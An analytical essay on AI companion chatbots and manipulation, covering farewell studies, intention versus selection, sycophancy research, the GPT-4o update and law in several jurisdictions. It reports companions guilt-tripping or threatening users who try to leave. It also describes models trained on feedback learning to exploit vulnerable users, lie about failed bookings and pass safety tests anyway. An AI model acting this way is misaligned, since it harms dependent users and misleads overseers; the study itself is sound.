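Abusive partners often try hardest to keep control when their partner leaves. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, looks at a much smaller departure, the end of a conversation. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In logs from two chatbots and data from an earlier experiment, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent of conversations included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to leave.

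They then tested six popular apps, with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". The coders found manipulation in 37.4 percent of the replies from five of the apps, and in none from the sixth, the well-being app Flourish. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai.

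Most of these replies were mild. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Language about restraining the user appeared in about 50 of the 1,000 replies. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some of the clinginess may come from how those characters were written. The apps sent such messages even after very short conversations, but the study doesn't show what they write to someone who has used them for a year.

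To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk with a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral one differed slightly, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

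| Reply to the goodbye | Average further stay | Average further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Offers to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

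Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report up to a fourteenfold increase in messages, but from a baseline close to zero, because few people answer "Goodbye and take care". Even the most effective reply kept people for little more than a minute and a half on average. That reply also gave them an obvious reason to stay, because they had to answer to hear what Jessie had to say.

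Curiosity explained much of the effect of that reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the manipulative replies produced. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me." Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just described grabbing their arm, and one offered to talk again after eight that evening.

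These results count against a close comparison with coercive control. The replies most like an abusive partner's, grabbing the user and begging them not to go, held people for about a minute or less and made readers much more inclined to quit the app. A company that cared only about keeping customers would do better to offer one more thing, which is manipulative but contains no threat. That offer kept people longest without making them want to leave for good.

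However, the experiment may underestimate guilt, because participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes and were paid to take part. A follow-up study with 1,160 people found that the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, but neither is long enough for much of a bond to form. The replies can also hurt people who have lived with abuse. One participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's farewell reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

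### Whether users are free to leave

A user can delete an app quickly, and it will not follow her to a new address, whereas leaving an abusive partner is often dangerous. Stark and Hester cite a British study in which more than 90 percent of women were abused after separating. They also describe research on 965 separating couples in Arizona. Among the women who reported forced sex, escalating violence or threats to their lives after the separation, 80 percent had experienced moderate or high coercive control during the marriage but little or no physical violence.

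Six of Chen and Hiniker's sixteen participants had ended their chatbot relationships, including the woman with the dress. None described losing money, a home or custody of a child as a result. One woman logged back in several years later and her Replika companion told her it had missed her, whereas an abusive ex-partner might have spent those years looking for her.

Leaving can still be hard. The same woman had doubted her decision when she first said goodbye. A 20-year-old man tried to give up the app Kindroid but went back because his companions seemed so alive when they waved and moved their mouths. Other users had companions that acted needy. One repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it, and said it didn't believe her when she swore that she did. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, another asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

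Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that part of the problem is that these relationships have no natural end. They quote a Replika user who realized that his companion existed only through their conversations. He worried about what would happen to her if he could no longer talk to her, and he had read that deleting his account would erase her. Nobody was making demands of him or threatening him, but he felt he couldn't simply leave. Other users have described guilt and shame about abandoning a companion, and some companions reportedly say that being abandoned hurts or frightens them.

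A similar difference exists among married couples. Stark and Hester describe interviews with divorcing mothers in which the most common pattern was "constraint through commitment", where people limited themselves or each other to preserve the marriage and family. A minority described "constraint through force", in which their husbands deprived them of their liberty and the control grew worse over time. The Replika user's reluctance looks like constraint through commitment. He took on a duty to a companion he cared about, although it may have been unable to suffer.

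An adult who can delete the app without being punished is free to leave in the sense that matters for coercive control. If she stays because the company or the chatbot has led her to believe that the chatbot will suffer without her, she has been deceived, and that may be a serious wrong. But deception and coercion call for different remedies. Telling her the truth about the chatbot might free her from the deception, whereas a woman whose husband will hurt her if she leaves gains little from understanding him better.

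This answer depends on what the user believes. A user convinced that her companion will die if she leaves may feel that deleting it is as impossible as abandoning a suicidal partner, and a child may be unable to judge such a claim. Companies could make leaving easier. Knox and colleagues mention the Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s that upset children by dying when they neglected it. Some Tamagotchis instead grew up, found a partner and moved out. Knox and colleagues offer hypotheses and did not test whether such an ending would help companion users.

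### Who benefits from obedience

Stark thought that men used coercive control to get time, money, sex or personal service from women. It is unclear who would have gained if the young woman had changed her dress, because the chatbot would not have been at the party and Character.AI earns nothing from what its users wear.

Chen and Hiniker define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in ways that benefit the product instead of themselves. The idea is older than companion chatbots. For example, a shopping site uses such a pattern if customers who want to decline an offer must click a button that expresses disappointment. Companion chatbots offer many more opportunities for these patterns, because users talk to them every day and often want to make up after a quarrel.

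The concept applies whether or not the chatbot has a mind, and it describes the BIMOBIMO case well, since the woman's wish to repair the relationship led her to a payment screen. It also covers a companion that ends every message with another question. But it doesn't fit the most alarming conduct in the study, the suicide threat, as well. The threat made the woman afraid to try another AI relationship, so the industry probably lost a customer. Possessive characters may keep other users interested, but the study doesn't show this.

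The concept is also much broader than coercive control. A companion may take up a user's evening by asking too many questions, without threatening or punishing anyone. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions let users leave, match the intimacy they want and allow room for a life outside the relationship. These are good rules for a product, whether or not breaking them is abuse.

Control does not always require someone who benefits from it. Suppose a man with paranoid delusions locks his wife in because he believes the neighbors want to poison her. He gains nothing except perhaps some relief from his fear, but she is still unfree. He controls her because he can tell whether she has obeyed and can make her life worse if she hasn't. Few of the companions in these studies could do either. They could repeat an abusive partner's demands and insults, but they usually had to rely on the user's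 own account of what she did, and could punish her only with more words or by ceasing to express affection.

Withdrawing affection could be enough to control someone who depends on it. The BIMOBIMO boyfriend blocked the woman when they argued. If he had blocked her every time she saw a friend, and unblocked her only when she promised to stay at home, he would have been controlling her life, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that or profited from it.

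## What optimization can produce without an intention

A companion chatbot could come to block a woman every time she saw a friend, even if nobody planned it. Suppose users it blocked often came back to apologize, and the company kept whichever version brought the most people back. Blocking would then become more common. The woman might well say that the chatbot was trying to isolate her, but only some meanings of "trying" require anyone to want her isolated.

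### Three meanings of "trying"

A companion chatbot might answer "goodnight" with "Fine, I'll just sit here alone." Someone who says the chatbot is trying to make the user stay may be describing a *designer's aim*, meaning that a writer at the company wrote the line to make users stay. The aim is the writer's, just as an alarm clock is trying to wake people only in the sense that somebody built it to.

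The speaker may instead mean a *selected effect*, an effect that explains why the line is there. The philosopher Larry Wright used this idea in 1973 to explain what biologists mean by a function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only the pumping is a function. Some orchids look like female bees, and the males that try to mate with them spread their pollen. The orchid's shape has the function of fooling bees, although orchids have no intentions. Similarly, keeping users would be a selected effect of the companion's line if the line became common because earlier users stayed when they read it.

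Or the speaker may mean that the model has a *represented goal*. It internally represents the user staying, and it picks the line because it predicts that the line will make the user stay. A chess program similarly compares moves by how likely each one is to lead to a win.

The difference matters when the line stops working, because a chatbot with a represented goal would try something else, while one with only a selected effect would keep writing the line until somebody retrained it. The chatbot may also not be trying to do anything in any of these senses. A model that learned from thousands of novels may write the line because sulking lovers in novels talk like that.

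### A test for intention

Nobody can yet read a large model's goals reliably from its internal numbers, but researchers can change the situation and see whether the model behaves differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suits such tests. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

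The formal version compares expected utilities. Write *π* for the way the agent behaves, *π′* for some other way it could have behaved, and *O* for the outcome. In the simplest case, the agent intends *O* if

E[utility under *π*] ≤ E[utility under *π′*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *π*].

The full definition can fix several outcomes together, because people often act for more than one reason. It excludes side effects by requiring that no smaller set of outcomes would suffice.

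Under this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that intended to keep a user by making her feel guilty would also intend the guilt. If it intended to keep her by making her doubt her own judgment, so that she came back for advice, it would also intend the doubt. But if she also lost sleep, and this did not help keep her there, the lost sleep would be a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

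Ward and colleagues apply the idea to real systems. One program had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the program ignored the coin and ran to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. In another test, a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which is evidence that it had intended to get the user medical help.

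Somebody could test the sulking companion in the same way, by telling it that the user will stay for another hour whatever it writes. If it still sulks, keeping her there was not a sufficient reason for the sulking. If it stops, the result is harder to interpret. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4 would translate French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence alerted it to what the text was about. Similarly, a lover in a story stops sulking when the other person decides to stay, so a model only continuing the story would stop too. The test is therefore better at ruling out an intention than at establishing one.

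### An invented example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much selection can do without any represented goal. Suppose a companion can answer a goodbye with a neutral reply, a question or a guilt-inducing complaint. At first it nearly always gives the neutral reply, but the other two keep more users in the app. Training multiplies each reply's share by exp(20 × its retention rate), where the retention rate is the fraction of users who stay. It then divides the results by their total so that the shares add up to 100 percent.

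| Reply | Share at first | Users who stay | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Sleep well." | 80% | 10% | 7.4 | 5.9 | 9% |
| Question: "How did the exam go?" | 15% | 20% | 54.6 | 8.2 | 12% |
| Guilt: "You always leave me." | 5% | 35% | 1,096.6 | 54.8 | 80% |

(The new shares add up to 101 percent because of rounding.) The complaint was rare and is now the usual reply, and the proportion of users who stay has risen from about 13 to 31 percent. The formula, a standard one, gives the best result for a company that rewards retention but penalizes the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. The number 20 sets how strongly the reward counts against that penalty. If it were 5, the complaint would reach only 14 percent.

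Nothing in this process represents the user or wants to control her. The calculation contains three replies and three rates, and nobody at the company needs to have read the replies. But the process can increase a reply's share only if that share starts above zero, so the complaint must originate elsewhere, most likely in human writing in the training data.

The result also depends on what the company measures. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment, begging made readers more inclined to quit the app, so if a company counted canceled subscriptions, training might remove the complaint.

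The process can even appear to target particular people. Suppose the model's reply can depend on what the user wrote earlier, and the complaint keeps 60 percent of users who have mentioned being lonely but annoys everyone else and keeps only 5 percent of them. If the other figures stay the same, lonely users will get the complaint more than 99 percent of the time and other users about 1 percent of the time. Anyone who read those conversations would probably conclude that the chatbot was preying on lonely people.

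### Models that learned whom to exploit

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Most of the simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Descriptions of the gameable users suggested that they were gullible or overdependent, but the result did not depend on the model having this information.

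In another setting, the model had to book travel with software that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In effect, a model rewarded only for avoiding bad ratings learned to cover up its failure by making users doubt their plans.

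Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. A general test is unlikely to detect behavior that appears only with a few vulnerable users.

It is less clear whether these models had represented goals. When the researchers let a model write private notes before replying, the notes usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed a willingness to deceive. Williams and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. Unlike the calculation with three replies, these models must have registered something about each user, because they treated gameable and other users differently. But a model could tell trusting people from skeptical ones without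 wanting to control them, just as a spam filter distinguishes between senders without wanting anything from them.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward harmful replies. The study therefore shows what training does with such feedback, not how common the feedback is. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, so a quirk of Llama is an unlikely explanation. Two percent is also a modest assumption, since it seems very likely that at least that many people sometimes approve of advice that is bad for them.

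In a 2024 experiment, researchers produced gaslighting more directly. They had ChatGPT write 2,000 conversations in which a psychologist leads a client to think badly of himself, then trained open models on the results. The trained models scored about 29 percent lower on the researchers' measure of resistance to gaslighting prompts, while models whose training included safe replies scored about 12 percent higher. The experiment showed that models can learn the style from examples, but not whether gaslighting would emerge by itself, because people had asked for it at every step.

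### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

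A second round of selection took place when OpenAI chose which version to release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers made many candidate versions and tested the best few on some users. Users preferred the replies from a version called HH and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway, and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained loudly.

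OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model was "slightly" off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, apparently before the release. If they are right, the people who decided to release the model had a more specific warning than OpenAI's account suggests, which matters for blame.

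On either account, the designers wanted a chatbot that people would like and return to. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, attributed the flattery to excessive attention to short-term feedback and referred to "unintended side effects". Approval was a selected effect of the flattery, because training made agreeable replies more common when users rated them highly. Neither account contains evidence that the model had a represented goal of pleasing anyone, and the flattery can be explained without such a goal.

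The update lasted only a few days, so it can't explain the months of messages in the lawsuits. But OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less agreeable and pushed back more against delusional thinking. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement for February 2026, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and some of them protested. The pressure to make chatbots agreeable therefore comes partly from users who know what they are choosing.

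### Why agreement wins

Selection for approval can produce harm only if people approve of replies that are bad for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this using conflicts between people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases on average. Across all the study's question types, the models affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, so the figures may not hold for current models.

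Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25 percent higher on being in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, telling people whether a reply came from an AI or a human didn't significantly change how much it swayed their judgment.

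In the preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that the agreeable chatbot made reconciliation less likely because it mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and was less likely to discuss their point of view. It didn't have to criticize a friend or spouse to have this effect.

The "dependence" in the paper's title is mostly an intention to return after one conversation, which is very different from the dependence of an abused partner. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the disagreeing chatbot told people they were in the wrong, so some of the difference may come from that criticism and not from the flattery.

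*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by running longer and including a neutral chatbot for comparison. Its 1,364 participants either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with one that agreed with them, challenged them or stayed neutral. Although the researchers wiped the chatbots' memory after each conversation, people felt better understood by the agreeable chatbot as the weeks went by, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

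That is a small drop, and they spent no less time with other people. Three weeks may be too short for someone to drift away from friends, or the effect may never go beyond mild disappointment. Still, Ibrahim and colleagues show that a chatbot can make other people seem less rewarding just by being easy to talk to. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the agreeable one. If a company trained a chatbot on those choices, the chatbot would become more agreeable, and any effect that agreement has on friendships would come with it.

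### Manipulation without an intention to manipulate

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define manipulation so that it covers cases like these. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses four possible elements of manipulation. A system has an incentive for a behavior if that behavior increases its reward in training. It has intent if people can understand it as planning how the behavior will serve an objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't realize how the system is trying to change them. It causes harm, roughly, if the person would have been better off without its action.

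They do not settle on a definition, because each element has a problem. An incentive to manipulate isn't enough, since a system may never learn to act on it. Intent is hard to measure, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation. For example, a model trying random replies early in training might happen to write something covert and harmful that raises its reward, and a definition that counts this as manipulation seems too broad.

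The idea of a selected effect helps with that last difficulty. It excludes a fluke, because the reply hasn't become common through its effect on people, but it includes the complaint in the invented example, even though nothing planned it. It therefore does most of what Carroll and colleagues want from intent, which is to separate a systematic pattern from chance. It doesn't require deliberation, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks manipulation has to be deliberate.

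Covertness is a weaker fit. Someone who reads "You always leave me" can see that the reply is meant to make her feel guilty, but not that the company kept it because it had worked on other people. If not knowing about the training process made a reply covert, almost everything a chatbot writes would be covert. Carroll and colleagues classify pressure that someone notices but doesn't accept as coercion, which leaves a person able to think clearly but with only one acceptable option. Gaslighting is closer to manipulation, because it damages the victim's judgment and tends to fail once she recognizes it, whereas a woman can recognize coercive control and still be unable to escape it.

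The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person a good reason for it. One example is a salesman who will say anything to close a sale. He may not be trying to deceive anyone, and some of what he says may be true, but he would say it whether or not it was true. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, similarly holds that manipulators may be reckless about their methods without realizing they are manipulating.

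Klenk's account fits a company that releases whichever version brings people back without asking why they return. Whether it fits OpenAI in April 2025 depends on how seriously managers took the testers' doubts. It fits the chatbot itself less well, because Klenk's manipulator must still want to influence someone, and only someone who could have taken more care can be careless. The account therefore gives more support to the view that the company is the wrongdoer than to the view that chatbots are literally abusive.

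In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive strategies, "whether intentional or emergent", that steer people towards things they might not otherwise believe or do. They judge these patterns by observable impact, since outsiders often can't tell whether anyone intended them. This is practical for someone reviewing transcripts, but the definition itself uses the word "manipulative", so it doesn't explain which impacts count as manipulative. Thirty-four people compared sample replies for the study and disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the companies, some the model and some the users. A minority liked certain dark patterns because they found them comforting or convenient.

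### Which features of abuse need an intention

Gaslighting and coercive control each combine features with different requirements. In the table, "neither" means that imitation or error can produce the feature without an intending agent, human or not, and without selection for that effect.

| Feature | Concept | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting an accurate memory | Gaslighting | Neither |
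| Blaming the person's mind for the disagreement | Gaslighting | Neither |
| Loss of self-trust | Gaslighting | Neither |
| Causing self-doubt because it keeps people dependent | Gaslighting | Selection for an effect |
| Deliberate misrepresentation | Gaslighting | An intending agent |
| Wanting to leave someone no standing to disagree | Gaslighting | An intending agent |
| Demands, insults and threatening words | Coercive control | Neither |
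| Loss of contact with friends | Coercive control | Neither |
| Discouraging friendships because isolation keeps people | Coercive control | Selection for an effect |
| Punishing disobedience | Coercive control | Selection for an effect |
| Subjecting someone to another's will | Coercive control | An intending agent |
| Singling out people because they are easy to influence | Both | Selection for an effect |

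A system can shift blame onto users without intending to. When a website displays "wrong password" because its own server has failed, some users will believe that they made the mistake. Sydney's remark that the user's phone must be faulty could likewise have come from imitating people who argue that way. Knox and colleagues list training data, badly chosen optimization targets and commercial incentives as possible causes of harmful traits in companions, and training data can have this effect without the other two.

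Another possible reason to question the entry on causing self-doubt is that companies earn nothing directly from users' loss of confidence, though they may profit from it indirectly. A woman who no longer trusts her reading of her friends' messages may ask her chatbot to interpret every one. If replies that undermined confidence brought users like her back more often, training on return visits would make those replies more common. None of the studies shows that this has happened. Flattery also seems to bring people back and is less likely to drive them away, so training may seldom favor replies that undermine confidence.

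Punishment is harder to classify. Some philosophers think that punishing someone means condemning them, which would require an agent with attitudes. Dutton and colleagues' account of coercion requires only a demand, a bad consequence for refusing, and some check on whether the person complied, all of which selection could produce. Chen and Hiniker describe companion chatbots whose expressions of love depended on how much the user invested in the relationship. If selection favored such replies because users who lost affection then gave up other plans, the loss of affection would work as a punishment. If the model was only copying a lovers' quarrel from a novel, the same reply would hurt but wouldn't be a punishment. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need more than a single transcript, such as the company's training records or a test of whether the affection returned when the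 user complied.

Deliberate misrepresentation requires a speaker to choose a false statement because it will mislead. A false statement that merely spread because it misled people doesn't qualify. Some orchids attract insects with false signals that spread in the same way, but the orchids aren't lying. An AI system could deliberately misrepresent something if it had a represented goal that depended on the user believing something false, and Ward and colleagues' test could provide evidence of this. This entry could therefore apply to a chatbot that plans well enough to mislead someone on purpose, even if the chatbot feels nothing.

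The most disputable entry is subjection to another's will, which comes from Evan Stark's description of coercive control as subordinating women to "an alien will". Selection can steadily push a user towards, for example, spending more hours in the app, and she may end up with as little time for her friends as if a jealous man had forbidden her to see them. But a jealous man can change his demands, so she would have to keep working out what he wants, whereas a retention rate has no wishes to anticipate. If the people who set the retention target know what it does to users like her and keep it anyway, she is subject to their will.

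## What the law should ask: intention, effect or design

Suppose Nora, a 26-year-old, has paid for eight months for an app whose AI companion plays her boyfriend. One evening she writes that she wants to end the relationship, and the companion replies that it will hurt itself if she goes. She stays. Over the next three months she tries to leave twice more and gets the same answer. She sees less of her friends because the companion sends sulky replies when she mentions them, and her doctor eventually diagnoses depression. After the second attempt she emailed the company about the threats, but nobody replied.

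The young woman whose companion objected to her dress received a similar threat and left anyway. Nora gives in and gets worse, so hers is about as strong as a case against a companion chatbot could be without a death. What she would have to prove still depends heavily on where she lives and which law she uses.

### Abuse offences

In England and Wales, section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes controlling or coercive behavior a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant did this repeatedly or continuously, that the defendant and the victim were "personally connected", that the behavior had a serious effect on the victim, and that the defendant knew or ought to have known that it would. Distress counts as a serious effect if it substantially disrupts the victim's daily life. McGlynn and colleagues point out that the government's guidance gives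 social isolation, anxiety and depression as examples. Nora could show repeated threats and effects of this kind.

The prosecution would still fail. Software is not a legal person, so nobody can charge the companion. A company can commit many crimes, but this offence requires a marriage, a family tie, a shared child or an "intimate personal relationship". McGlynn and colleagues think a court is unlikely to describe a relationship with a chatbot as either personal or intimate, and that doing so would perhaps be inappropriate. Nora's relationship with the company is even less personal or intimate, since she may not know its name.

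English law also makes it hard to attribute the threats to the company. Prosecutors generally have to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will" committed the crime, and no director threatened Nora. They can't treat the company as an accessory either, because an accessory helps somebody else commit a crime and no human committed this one. Swansea University's *Researchers at Law School involved in a new report on AI chatbots* presents McGlynn and colleagues' findings as support for action in a policing bill that was before Parliament in early 2026. That bill also proposed to make companies liable more often for crimes by their senior managers, but prosecutors would still have to show that a senior manager committed the crime.

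The main obstacle to applying the offence to chatbots is that it requires a relationship between two people. Intention is less of an obstacle. The offence has already moved some way from Evan Stark's "malevolent" conduct, and what a defendant "ought to have known" depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would have known. A manager who had read fifty emails like Nora's might well meet that test. Parliament could remove the relationship requirement for chatbots, but that would put a product safety offence in a domestic abuse statute.

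Harassment law requires no relationship. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, Nora could sue over a course of conduct that the company knew, or ought to have known, amounted to harassment. The Court of Appeal has held that British Gas could be liable for a series of threatening letters to a former customer, apparently generated by a computer fault. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that courts could extend this reasoning to chatbots, though none had done so by March 2026. The company would object that the British Gas customer never asked for the letters, while Nora opened the app every day. She could best respond by pointing to her three attempts to leave and the email.

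### The EU's ban on manipulation

If Nora lived in the European Union, a regulator could turn to Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

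The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted Nora to stay, but "purposefully" seems to make the company's purpose relevant again. A 2026 joint analysis by Sciences Po's DIGILAW Clinique, a Paris law clinic, and BEUC, the European consumer organization, tries to resolve this. It reads the word as product safety law would, as referring to the product's intended use rather than the developer's state of mind. On this reading, the ban could cover an app sold as a devoted boyfriend even if nobody planned the threats. A company would probably reply that suicide threats are a malfunction, not an intended use. Either side could cite the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which describe purposefully manipulative techniques as ones designed to influence behavior, usually by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities.

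It would be easier to show that the threat was deceptive, because it presented the character as something Nora could hurt by leaving. She also made an identifiable decision, since she had said she was leaving and then stayed.

Another difficulty is how much psychological harm a regulator must show to meet the "significant harm" threshold. In the summary of its analysis, the clinic complains that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, but in its discussion of the guidelines it concludes that such harm counts. Judging by the guidelines' examples, a companion meets the threshold when it creates dependency or addiction that could lead to self-harm or harm to others. The clinic and BEUC object that this allows manipulation that does less harm. Nora's depression might be enough, but the same threats to a more resilient user probably would not be.

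Teo and colleagues object more broadly that the article mixes subjective and objective standards, which they think suits a ban badly because people's experiences of companions vary so much. This objection is not strong by itself, since courts often have to combine a person's actual reaction with what a company could have expected. Their more important objection is that the article looks for a distorted decision, when many users become dependent gradually, without making any decision that a court could examine. The guidelines accept that significant harm can build up over time, and leave the assessment to individual cases. If Nora had not tried to leave three times, she could show a court only that she had opened the app on many evenings.

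Article 5(1)(b) bans the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and does not require a purposeful technique. According to the clinic and BEUC, however, it does not cover loneliness or grief, although lonely and grieving people are among the most likely users of AI companions.

Regulators have found other laws easier to use. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for failings that had little to do with what the chatbot wrote to users who were attached to it: the company had identified no legal basis for processing personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages.

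### Design duties

Other laws set requirements for how companies build or run the product, so a court can assess compliance without deciding what anyone intended. Fraser and colleagues compare laws in New York and California with an Australian industry code, which all took effect between November 2025 and March 2026. They sort the measures into limits on access and content, measures aimed at the user's relationship with the chatbot, and accountability measures.

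| | California (SB 243) | New York | Australia's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and content | A protocol on suicide and self-harm content; limits on sexual content for minors | A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk |
| Relationship | Reminders that it is an AI, for minors and for adults who might be misled | Reminders at the start and every three hours | Few explicit measures |
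| Accountability | Users can sue; annual reports on crisis referrals | Attorney general can seek penalties | Complaints system, annual reports, dedicated safety staff, fines of nearly AUD 50 million |

New York's law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, although Fraser and colleagues write that injured users can sue under both American laws. The laws also differ on assistants. California exempts systems "used only for" purposes such as customer service or productivity, so its law appears to cover ChatGPT. New York exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues sensibly recommend that other legislatures include assistants, since users become attached to them too.

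All three regimes were written to address users' suicidal thoughts, children or harmful content, and none directly covers Nora's situation. California's comes closest because it requires a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content from reaching users, and a companion's threat to hurt itself is arguably such content. New York's protocol depends on what the user expresses, and Nora never said she was suicidal. Under New York's law, she would also get a reminder every three hours that her boyfriend is a program, but she already knows that. In Australia she could complain to the company, which might have to pass her complaint to the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner.

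An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to stop using unpredictable rewards and similar techniques to increase engagement. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed this requirement, which was the part most relevant to dependence.

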